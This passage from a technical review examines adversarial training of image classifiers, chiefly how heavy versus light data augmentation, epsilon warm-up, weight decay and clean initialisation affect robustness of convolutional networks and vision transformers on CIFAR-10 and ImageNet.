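*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) complicates this advice with results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Solarising again hurt when used alone, as did two automatic contrast adjustments, but including all three in RandAugment's pool still improved robustness. Variety may help more when data are scarcer, even if some of it comes from operations that hurt when used alone.

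### How much difficulty a network can take

Weight averaging turned out not to be strictly necessary. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated two properties of an augmentation. Diversity is how much it varies from one use to the next. Hardness is how much more vulnerable it makes images, measured with a network M that was adversarially trained without augmentation:

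$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

If M scores 50% on the original images and 40% on rotated ones, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. Li and Spratling trained networks with twelve individual transformations, most of them at seven levels of hardness, and with several combined augmentations. They found roughly three phases. At low hardness, some transformations raise both clean and robust accuracy, because the network has the capacity to fit the more varied images. At higher hardness, clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising, because the reduction in overfitting still outweighs the worse fit. At still higher hardness, both decline, even though overfitting continues to shrink. The hardness at which robust accuracy starts to decline depends strongly on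 the network's capacity.

More diversity at a fixed hardness generally improved both accuracies. Li and Spratling therefore designed an augmentation with varied crops and moderate hardness. A model trained with it, without averaging, was significantly more robust at the end of training than the early-stopped baseline. *AROID* (2023) extends this idea by training a second network to choose augmentations of suitable hardness for each image.

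Their work also shows that a weak attack can give misleading results. Tack and colleagues had reported that AutoAugment, an automatically designed mix of operations, nearly removed robust overfitting and improved the best checkpoint, but they compared augmentations using only 10-step PGD. Li and Spratling found that PGD could overestimate the robustness of networks trained with AutoAugment. Under AutoAttack, AutoAugment reached 48.7% accuracy, only half a point above the 48.2% from early stopping.

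*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that strong augmentation also fails because the network trains on one kind of image and is tested on another. It proposes training on simply and heavily augmented images together. This is compatible with the capacity explanation, since using capacity on images unlike those in the test set does the most harm when capacity is limited.

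The CIFAR-10 results suggest that augmentation helps a network that would otherwise memorise its attacked training images, provided it can still fit the harder images that augmentation produces. Weight averaging increases this benefit if snapshots from late in training stay equally accurate and continue to differ from one another. The same augmentation lowers robust accuracy in a network that already struggles to fit its training images.

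### Pre-trained transformers on small datasets

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested augmentation on ViT-B and Swin-B at ε = 8/255, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes with roughly 13,000 training images. A ViT-B trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 clearly underfit, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images. Starting from ordinary ImageNet-1k pretraining improved the fit and raised robustness by about 20 points.

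Mo and colleagues tested augmentations on pre-trained transformers. CutMix, MixUp and the two together all improved ViT-B's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, while RandAugment lowered it. The results for Swin-B on Imagenette were similar. They concluded that RandAugment is too difficult for transformers under attack, and saw the gains from CutMix and MixUp as a difference from convolutional networks. They did not use weight averaging in this comparison.

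The gains under AutoAttack can also be estimated by comparing a reported experiment that uses cropping and flipping with another that adds CutMix and MixUp. The other settings appear to match.

| Network and dataset | Crop and flip | With CutMix and MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 45.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Swin-B, Imagenette | 74.0% | 74.6% |

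All four changes are positive but small. The Imagenette figures are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so Swin-B's gain there amounts to three images.

Mo and colleagues also doubled training from 40 to 80 epochs, which didn't help either network and may have reduced final robustness. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until it fell tenfold twice near the end, at epochs 36 and 38 in the short run and 75 and 78 in the long one. Doubling the length therefore mainly extended the phase with large updates. The experiment apparently used only cropping and flipping, so it didn't test whether heavy augmentation makes a longer run worthwhile. The datasets are also small, and 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 cover only four million images, about as many as three epochs on ImageNet-1k.

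### Extra data, hard images and longer training

If augmentation works by preventing memorisation, it should help less when a network has plenty of real data. Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 external images to CIFAR-10, which eliminated robust overfitting. CutMix then lowered WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.1% to 62.1% but raised the much larger WRN-70-16's from 65.9% to 66.6%. They attribute the loss to the smaller network's limited capacity. Against ℓ2 attacks, where robust accuracy was about 80%, CutMix improved even the smaller network by 0.9 points. Whether CutMix helps therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of the attack as well as the size of the network.

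More recent work shows that the network memorises the hardest training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. After the learning-rate drop, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest barely changed. They also trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and one without them. Under attack, the first network classified up to 100% of these images correctly, and the second classified 0% correctly. The second network had evidently learned little from the rest of the dataset that helped it classify these images.

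Removing the 10,000 hardest images late in training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues propose stronger label smoothing for harder images as a gentler alternative to removing them.

These results support the link between memorisation and robust overfitting, and they suggest how augmentation can both help and hurt. A hard image is more difficult to memorise when it looks different every time. But heavy augmentation also turns some easy images into hard ones, from which the network may learn little that helps on test images. The benefit of removing hard images shrank at smaller ε, so it may not carry over to ImageNet at 4/255.

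Evidence on combining augmentations is weaker. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness comes from combining varied augmentations with soft labels. They trained CIFAR-10 networks without generating new adversarial examples at each step. In one comparison, they added AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image, to Random Erasing, and accuracy under PGD rose from 19.2% to 33.6%. They didn't test with AutoAttack, though the gain agrees with Li and Spratling's results on diversity. They also report that an adversarially trained network had 49.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 68.0% under ten-step PGD. With equal budgets, the ten-step attack should reduce accuracy at least as much, so these measurements are hard to trust.

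Synthetic data provide a stronger test. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with and without 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They used weight averaging and label smoothing, and tested the last checkpoint instead of stopping early. After 1,000 epochs on real images alone, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, it was 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Some of the gap may reflect the lack of early stopping, which hurts an overfitted network most. Still, a 17-point gain from more varied data is what one would expect if the transformer had been overfitting.

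With enough data, longer training also helped. Going from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised ViT-B's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%. The accuracy of a larger ViT-L rose from 72.2% at 2,000 epochs to 75.0% at 10,000. The contrast with Mo and colleagues' 80-epoch runs suggests that the benefit of a long schedule depends on how much new data it includes.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may also explain part of the contrast. Mo and colleagues used SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which worked best for their pre-trained transformers. When Wu and colleagues replaced a newer optimiser called Lion with SGD, their ViT-B's clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 75.1%. The poor fit that Mo and colleagues saw when training from scratch may therefore have come partly from the optimiser and the short schedule, and the same transformers may have ample capacity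 to overfit in a different training set-up.

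## The light recipe for vision transformers

When Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with the ordinary ImageNet recipe, it did worse than a much older convolutional design. Their XCiT-S12, with 26 million parameters, reached 28.7% robust accuracy, while another group's ResNet-50 of about the same size had reached 35.5%. In ordinary training XCiT is the more accurate of the two. They suspected the recipe rather than the architecture, and raised XCiT-S12 to 41.8% with three changes:

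- Light augmentation: random cropping, horizontal flips and colour jitter, without MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment or Random Erasing.
- ε warm-up: the perturbation budget rises linearly from zero to 4/255 over the first 10 epochs.
- Larger weight decay: 0.5 instead of 0.05.

The result was 3.6 points above the top ImageNet model on RobustBench at the time, a convolutional network with 2.6 times as many parameters.

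Most other settings came from DeiT's recipe. The models started from random weights and trained for 110 epochs with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. The attack was a single FGSM step from a random starting point within the budget, so each image needed two passes per epoch, or 220 in total.

### Sixteen combinations of augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues searched for these settings using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They compared four architectures, then five lengths of warm-up, sixteen combinations of augmentation and seven values of weight decay. All but the architecture comparison used XCiT-N12, a tiny network with 3 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy on 5,000 validation images with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which gives somewhat higher figures than the full AutoAttack.

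The sixteen combinations cover every way of switching MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing on or off. All runs include light augmentation. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| | Nothing more | Random Erasing | RandAugment | RandAugment and Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 39.22% (66.78%) | 39.22% (67.28%) | 37.64% (65.34%) | 37.62% (64.76%) |
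| MixUp | 38.56% (61.04%) | 38.26% (60.46%) | 36.74% (57.16%) | 35.70% (55.64%) |
| CutMix | 36.30% (61.62%) | 35.74% (61.70%) | 32.92% (56.64%) | 32.40% (55.64%) |
| MixUp and CutMix | 38.18% (62.04%) | 37.20% (59.80%) | 36.06% (57.60%) | 35.38% (55.96%) |

Using all four operations lowered robust accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 10.8 points compared with using none. Random Erasing alone did no harm, but Debenedetti and colleagues left it out to keep the recipe simple.

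For each operation, eight pairs of runs differ only in whether they use it, so averaging over those pairs gives a rough estimate of its effect. RandAugment and CutMix each lowered robust accuracy in all eight pairs, by 2.3 points on average. Random Erasing never raised it and lowered it by 0.5 points on average. MixUp lowered it by 1.1 points without CutMix and raised it by 2.4 points with CutMix.

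This gain probably comes from how the software combines MixUp and CutMix. Debenedetti and colleagues adapted timm's training script, which by default uses only one of the two on each batch. If they kept that default, adding MixUp to CutMix replaced half of the CutMix batches with MixUp batches, which were less harmful.

CutMix did worse than MixUp, which is surprising because it did better on CIFAR-10 and preserves more local detail. On CIFAR-10, though, CutMix helped by preventing overfitting, and it needed weight averaging to do so. A network with 3 million parameters probably overfits little.

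That doesn't explain why the two operations differ. Used alone, they lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts (5.7 points for MixUp and 5.2 for CutMix), but MixUp lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 for CutMix. MixUp may have done less harm because it fades the objects, which makes the perturbation larger relative to them. Training with a larger perturbation budget usually improves robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, so this could have offset part of the robustness lost to MixUp.

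### ε warm-up

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and it has learned no patterns strong enough to survive an attack. ε warm-up lets it begin on nearly unaltered images. In epoch t of a warm-up lasting T epochs, the budget is roughly

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

With ε = 4/255 and T = 10, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2 after five epochs and by up to 4 from the tenth epoch on.

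The idea was not new, and on CIFAR-10 it had made little difference. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* tested warm-ups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs on a ResNet-18, and robust accuracy stayed between 48.2% and 48.5%, against 48.5% without one. XCiT-N12 benefited much more:

| Warm-up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (APGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
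| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that transformers need the easier start because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images than ResNets. But on the full dataset, warm-up improved XCiT-S12, a transformer of the same family, by only 0.7 points, so network size and the amount of data probably matter too. An epoch on 100 classes contains about a tenth as many weight updates as an epoch on all 1,000, so a network that starts badly has fewer updates in which to recover. Because epochs on the full dataset are longer, Debenedetti and colleagues shortened the warm-up there to 10 epochs, which still covers about five times as many images as 20 epochs on the subset.

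The warm-up runs seem to have used heavy augmentation, because the result with 20 epochs (34.9%) is close to the 35.4% reached with all four operations in the augmentation search. So they don't show how much warm-up helps under light augmentation. Warm-up may matter most when training is close to failing. At ε = 8/255, XCiT-S12 failed to train with the ordinary recipe until Debenedetti and colleagues added the warm-up.

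### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. In AdamW, each update first multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 and then takes the step based on the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,u$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and u the optimiser's step. With the learning rate of 0.0005 used here, a weight decay of 0.05 shrinks the weights by 0.0025% per update, and 0.5 shrinks them by 0.025%. An epoch on the full dataset takes about 2,500 updates at a batch size of 512, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 6% per epoch at the smaller setting and 46% at the larger one.

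Debenedetti and colleagues tried seven values on XCiT-N12, apparently with light augmentation and ε warm-up already in place:

| Weight decay | Robust accuracy (APGD) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% | 66.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.0% | 66.4% |
| 0.01 | 38.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.05 | 39.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.1 | 39.9% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.0% | 68.8% |
| 1.0 | 40.9% | 67.7% |

Weight decay values up to 0.05 made no clear difference. Raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 added 2.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.6 points of clean accuracy, but 1.0 was too high.

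They suggest that larger weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularisation lost by removing heavy augmentation. This is hard to reconcile with their view that heavy augmentation hurts because the attack already regularises the network enough. If XCiT-N12 had too much regularisation, ten times as much weight decay should have made it worse.

Weight decay may also have helped because increasing it acts like raising the learning rate for part of the network. XCiT rescales the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, to a fixed length, so the overall size of the weights that produce them doesn't affect the output. Shrinking these weights only makes the next update proportionally larger. Debenedetti and colleagues set the learning rate by DeiT's formula and did not vary it in the search, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

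### Results on the full dataset

A network is less likely to overfit a larger dataset, so light augmentation that worked on 100 classes should also be enough for 1,000. By the same reasoning, the best weight decay might have been lower on the full dataset, but 0.5 still beat 0.05.

The table shows results for XCiT-S12 on ImageNet-1k as Debenedetti and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Robust accuracy is measured under the full AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

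| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Add ε warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| Switch to light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
| Raise weight decay to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

Light augmentation accounts for most of the 13.1-point gain. Putting Random Erasing back into the finished recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 72.4%.

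Heavy augmentation lowered XCiT-N12's clean accuracy by 10.8 points and its robust accuracy by 3.8 points. It lowered XCiT-S12's robust accuracy by 9.4 points but did not reduce its clean accuracy.

Debenedetti and colleagues also checked whether XCiT's robust accuracy was high only because the attack was ineffective against it. As they raised ε, accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily, reaching about zero at 16/255. The gradient-free Square Attack caused no misclassifications beyond those caused by the other attacks, so unhelpful gradients are unlikely to explain the high accuracy.

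### Other networks and another kind of attack

Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more networks of 22 to 29 million parameters. One of them, PoolFormer-M12, resembles a transformer but replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring patches. The last column shows the same networks trained without any attack. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary recipe, then the light one.

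| Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Clean accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% → 41.78% | 71.68% → 72.34% | 80.53% → 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% → 37.90% | 66.30% → 66.80% | 74.61% → 73.38% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% → 34.72% | 65.88% → 66.16% | 76.84% → 75.74% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapse → 44.44% | collapse → 71.64% | 79.87% → 77.70% |

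Without an attack, all four networks did better with the ordinary recipe, by 1.1 to 2.2 points, but with an attack, all four did better with the light one. So with these architectures and this training set-up, light augmentation is better only when the network also has to resist an attack.

The effect varied widely between models. PoolFormer-M12's training collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues kept it at 0.05 and changed only the augmentation and the warm-up. These two changes gained PoolFormer-M12 0.6 points, which is within sampling error, but gained XCiT-S12 10.1 points. DeiT-S gained 5.2 points from all three changes together, and there is no breakdown for each change.

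The light recipe also worked against ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, it raised XCiT-S12's robust accuracy from 29.4% to 39.9%, DeiT-S's from 31.1% to 36.2%, and PoolFormer-M12's from 32.1% to 36.0%. XCiT-S12 lost half a point of clean accuracy, and the other two gained 1 to 2.5 points. ConvNeXt-T again collapsed with the ordinary recipe and reached 41.4% with the light one.

### Fine-tuning on smaller datasets

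A robust ImageNet network can be fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. To test whether the recipe matters for this, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on ImageNet at ε = 8/255 with each recipe, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs with an attack at the same ε. At this budget, a single attack step caused label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation, so they used two steps for the ImageNet stage. They included ε warm-up in the ordinary recipe here because training failed without it.

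| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → light | Robust accuracy, ordinary → light |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 86.18% → 87.59% | 58.84% → 61.74% |
| Oxford Flowers | 76.26% → 82.86% | 42.42% → 47.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.07% → 90.06% | 54.37% → 56.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.44% → 67.34% | 30.97% → 32.19% |

In every case, using the light recipe for the ImageNet stage gave higher robust accuracy than the ordinary recipe, by 1.2 to 5.5 points. Some of this benefit remained even after fine-tuning without any attack. After such fine-tuning on Caltech-101, the network trained with the light recipe had 17.1% robust accuracy, compared with 1.0% for the network trained with the ordinary recipe.

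On CIFAR-10, pre-training on ImageNet mattered much more than the choice of recipe. XCiT-S12 reached only 39.5% when trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 300 epochs, and 47.9% with additional synthetic images.

### Explanation 1: the attack uses up capacity

Debenedetti and colleagues give two explanations for the harm from heavy augmentation. The first is that adversarial training is already demanding, because the network has to classify correctly every image within ε of each training image. This takes much more capacity than classifying the training images alone, as in ordinary training. Heavy augmentation then adds distorted and blended images, each with its own surrounding region to learn. Learning these uses capacity but helps little, because they look unlike the test images and the attack already reduces memorisation.

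The results for XCiT-N12, a very small network, fit this account. It lost both clean and robust accuracy, and it generally lost more as the number of operations increased.

The results for the larger networks fit the capacity explanation less well. If XCiT-S12 had run short of capacity, its clean accuracy should also have fallen, but it didn't change. PoolFormer-M12 has slightly fewer parameters than XCiT-S12 and needs a third less computation per image, yet heavy augmentation hardly hurt it. Network size can't explain this difference, although architectures of similar size may differ in how easily they fit attacked images.

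A direct test would compare the two recipes' robust accuracy on unaugmented training images. If heavy augmentation causes underfitting, the heavily augmented recipe should do worse on these images too. Debenedetti and colleagues plot accuracy on training images for the light recipe but not the heavy one.

### Explanation 2: the training attack is too weak

The second explanation is that a network trained only on the weaker perturbations from a single-step attack may not learn to resist strong ones.

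To measure this, Debenedetti and colleagues compare the loss after k attack steps with the loss after a much stronger attack:

$$d_k = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k,\, y) - \mathcal{L}(x+\delta_O,\, y)}{\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_O,\, y)}$$

Here δ_k is the perturbation found in k steps, and δ_O is the one found by the stronger attack, PGD with 200 steps. If the loss is 1.8 after one step and 2.0 after 200, then d₁ = (1.8 − 2.0)/2.0 = −0.10, so the single-step loss is 10% lower than the 200-step loss. If the loss after one step is 1.2, then d₁ = −0.40. A value near zero means extra steps would add little to the loss.

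The measure depends on 200-step PGD coming close to the highest possible loss. A check on 32 images used up to 500 steps and 20 random starting points per image. For both XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50, the loss stopped rising after about 100 steps and differed little between starting points.

They then measured d_k on all 50,000 validation images at regular intervals during training. Throughout training, one-step attacks came closer to the strongest attack on XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than they did on ResNet-50. ConvNeXt behaved similarly to XCiT-S12. On XCiT-S12 with the ordinary recipe plus ε warm-up, one-step attacks were very weak, even compared with ResNet-50. Attacks were therefore most effective on the two networks that ended up most robust and least effective on the one that ended up least robust.

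This explanation accounts for XCiT-S12's unchanged clean accuracy. A network can learn to make one-step attacks less effective without learning to resist stronger ones. It then does well on its training attack and on unaltered images, and the weakness appears only under AutoAttack. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme form of this failure, and XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation may be a milder case.

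Comparing d_k between networks has some pitfalls. The measure divides by the strongest loss, so the same absolute gap counts for more in a network whose losses are low. MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing all make a network less confident, which changes its losses for reasons unrelated to the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also ran these measurements with the networks in training mode, so the losses of XCiT and ResNet-50, which use batch normalisation, differ somewhat from those at test time.

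### Cause or consequence?

The link between effective attacks and robustness doesn't show which causes the other. A single step works well if the gradient is nearly constant within ε of the input, because FGSM's linear approximation is then accurate. Adversarial training tends to make networks smooth in this sense. Anything that makes a network more robust could therefore also bring d₁ closer to zero, even if attack strength didn't cause the improvement.

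Weak attacks and a curved loss surface probably reinforce each other. Weak attacks leave the surface curved, which makes the next one-step attack weaker. Tracking d_k over time can't separate the two effects, because the two recipes differ from the start of training.

A better test would keep heavy augmentation and increase the number of attack steps. If weak attacks cause the harm, two or three steps should recover most of the lost robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues do not report such a run at ε = 4/255. They did find that adding a second step to the light recipe raised the robustness of a larger network, XCiT-L12, from 43.8% to 47.6%. So a weak training attack can lower robustness by several points, at least in some networks.

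A later experiment by Singh and colleagues is a closer test. They trained a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, starting from a network that had already had ordinary training. It reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one attack step and 47.5% with two, so heavy augmentation doesn't always make a one-step attack inadequate. The trouble with XCiT-S12 may have come from combining heavy augmentation with random initial weights, or from something specific to the architecture.

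XCiT-S12 lost robustness without losing clean accuracy, which is the main evidence that weak attacks contributed to the problem. The evidence does not establish that weak attacks started it.

### Conditions of the comparison

Debenedetti and colleagues measured the 9.4-point gain from light augmentation with ε warm-up on and weight decay at 0.05. Their step-by-step comparison made three changes in one order, so it tested four of the eight possible combinations. With a weight decay of 0.5, heavy augmentation might have done less harm or more.

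They also ran the augmentation search only on XCiT-N12, a very small network. On the same 100 classes, with the ordinary recipe, XCiT-S12 reached 54.8% robust accuracy and XCiT-N12 reached 30.5%. Some of this gap may come from extra training. They report showing each batch three times in the comparison of architectures, but XCiT-N12's figures match a run in the warm-up search, which did not repeat batches. Even so, the sixteen combinations might have ranked differently on a network that fits the 100 classes so much better.

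The short training schedule and random initial weights both favoured light augmentation. The ordinary recipe usually runs for about 300 epochs, but here it ran for 110. Because the network started from random weights, it also had to learn to recognise objects, cope with distorted images and resist attacks all at once.

Most settings had only one run, so small differences are hard to interpret. One setting, light augmentation with a weight decay of 0.05, seems to appear twice in the search, which gives some idea of the noise. The two runs reached 39.2% and 39.3% robust accuracy, and 66.8% and 67.2% clean accuracy. Variation this small could not produce the 9.4-point gain, but it makes the ranking among the best few combinations uncertain.

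The choice of checkpoint may also have affected the comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a one-step FGSM attack on the test images. This early stopping protects a lightly augmented network from robust overfitting, which removes one advantage that heavy augmentation could have had. FGSM is also a poor way to choose a checkpoint when one-step attacks are weak, as they were on XCiT-S12 with the ordinary recipe, because the highest-scoring checkpoint may simply be the one that weakens FGSM most. Singh and colleagues instead chose checkpoints on 4,000 separate images, and used a ten-step attack for their larger networks because a one-step attack barely distinguished between checkpoints. Selecting checkpoints with a stronger attack might have found a better one for the ordinary recipe and narrowed the gap.

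## How heavy augmentation was made to work

In some early runs with heavy augmentation, the network learned almost nothing. Researchers overcame this training collapse by making the first epochs easier in various ways. The largest gains came from clean initialisation, which means starting adversarial training from a network already trained normally on ImageNet-1k. With clean initialisation, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by about five points in 50 epochs, but it had no effect on the robust accuracy of a vision transformer of similar size.

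### The collapsed runs

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, ran into the problem when they tried to compare DeiT-S with ResNet-50 under equal conditions. They trained both for 100 epochs with a one-step attack. For DeiT-S they added RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, because it overfits without them in ordinary training. They had already dropped Random Erasing and stochastic depth to avoid regularising a short run too much. DeiT-S still reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. They concluded that images that are both heavily augmented and attacked are too hard for DeiT-S to learn from.

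Convolutional networks can fail in the same way. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same three augmentations, training became very unstable and sometimes collapsed completely. Debenedetti and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T collapsed with or without ε warm-up. Its clean and robust accuracy were both 0.08%, or four of 5,000 images, which is about what guessing would give. Singh and colleagues also report that a ConvNeXt failed to train from random weights with heavy augmentation, but they don't say when or how badly. They used a two-step attack, so the weakness of one-step attacks can't be the whole explanation.

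### Gradual augmentation and a slower learning rate

Bai and colleagues fixed their DeiT-S run by gradually strengthening augmentation over the first ten epochs, then keeping it at full strength for the rest of the run. RandAugment's magnitude, for example, went from 1 to 9. Accuracy under five-step PGD rose from about 4% to 44%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.50%. The network could evidently learn from heavily augmented adversarial images once it had got through the early epochs.

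Bai and colleagues also tried the usual recipe for convolutional networks, which has no strong augmentation and uses SGD instead of AdamW. Training was stable, but accuracy was lower than with gradual augmentation, by 6.6 points on clean images and 8.4 points under 100-step PGD. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the optimiser changed too. They attribute part of the drop to SGD. The gradients in a transformer's attention layers differ greatly in size, and AdamW evens out the resulting updates while SGD does not.

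A fairer comparison is with the light recipe, which also uses AdamW and brought DeiT-S to 37.9%. That is 2.4 points above the result Bai and colleagues reported for gradual augmentation, but they tested on all 50,000 validation images. Singh and colleagues list the gradual-augmentation network at 36.6% on RobustBench's 5,000 images, which cuts the lead to 1.3 points. The light recipe also uses ε warm-up and ten times the ordinary weight decay, so even this small difference may not come from augmentation.

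Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the first epoch and got 32.7% without a collapse. They suspect that training stayed stable because they warmed up the learning rate over ten epochs, compared with five for Bai and colleagues. This keeps the steps smaller while the gradients are least reliable. They did not test the explanation by changing the warm-up alone, and their ConvNeXt-T collapsed in the same study.

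Some results on small datasets support the view that the learning-rate schedule matters. Mo and colleagues trained a pre-trained Swin-B on CIFAR-10 with CutMix, MixUp and AdamW. When the learning rate started at its maximum and dropped later, Swin-B ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. With a cyclic schedule, which normally starts low and climbs, it reached 45.2%. Results on Imagenette followed the same pattern. ViT-B trained successfully with both schedules, so how much the schedule matters depends on the architecture.

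### Why the first epochs are fragile

A simple classifier shows how an attack can stop learning before it starts. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. An attacker who may change every value by ε can lower the correct answer's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The loss under attack is therefore

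$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big)$$

With all weights at zero, this loss is log 2 for every image. A small step from zero to weights w lowers the average loss only if the average of y w·x is greater than ε‖w‖₁. For classes of equal size, such a step exists only if the average images of the two classes differ by more than 2ε at some pixel. Otherwise the attacker can close the gap by pushing both classes towards each other, and the best classifier of this kind gives every image the same score. At ε = 4/255, the average images must differ by more than 8 levels out of 255, and those of two similar dog breeds may not differ that much.

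*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for linear classifiers with any number of classes: zero weights are optimal when ε is large enough. The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, which can combine pixels into patterns that survive the attack. But a deep network also starts with weights near zero, before it has learned any such patterns. During the first 2,000 updates of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a larger ε gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. In some cases the weights never moved far enough from there for the network to learn, and it ended up giving the same answer for every image.

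Heavy augmentation probably makes this worse, because blended and distorted images give the first updates a weaker signal while the attack still uses the full ε. Increasing augmentation gradually restores the signal, ε warm-up weakens the attack, and a low learning rate at the start limits the damage from bad steps.

It isn't clear how far these remedies can replace one another. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that ε warm-up allowed training at a wider range of learning rates, and that warming up the learning rate instead did not have similar benefits. On ImageNet, ε warm-up did not make heavy augmentation work for ConvNeXt-T.

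A run can also fail because its gradients are too large. Mo and colleagues found that vision transformers' gradients exploded at the start of adversarial training. Without gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, ViT-B and DeiT-S both ended at 10% on CIFAR-10. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3%. These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet and saw only cropped and flipped images, so clean initialisation and mild augmentation are not enough to prevent a collapse.

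### Starting from an ordinary classifier

Singh and colleagues propose clean initialisation because the first stages of adversarial training are easier for a network that already has a low loss on unaltered images. The benefit is not obvious, since adversarial training minimises a different loss, the one on attacked images. Bai and colleagues measured 0.0% robust accuracy for ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S networks at ε = 4/255. Under attack, an ordinary classifier may be confidently wrong and have a higher loss than a random network, which spreads its probability over all 1,000 classes for a loss of about 6.9.

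The benefit must therefore come from what the network has already learned. It has filters for edges, textures and parts of objects, and some of the larger patterns survive a change of 4/255. Adversarial training can then make the network rely more on these patterns and less on fragile ones, without having to find useful patterns while the attack obscures them. If the network's ordinary training used heavy augmentation, it can also already recognise blended and distorted images, so the attack is the only new difficulty.

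Other experiments fit this account. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that could not fit their training images at a large ε when they started from random weights, but could when they started from weights trained at a smaller ε. The networks therefore had enough capacity. Clean initialisation is the same method with the smaller ε set to zero.

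The kind of pre-training also seems to matter, with training on classification helping where more general training on images did not. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that Swin-B gained robustness much faster when it started from weights trained to classify the larger ImageNet-21k dataset than when it started from random weights. Weights from SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, gave a learning curve close to that of a random start. For ViT-B, starting from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was worse than starting from random weights (42.8% against 49.7%).

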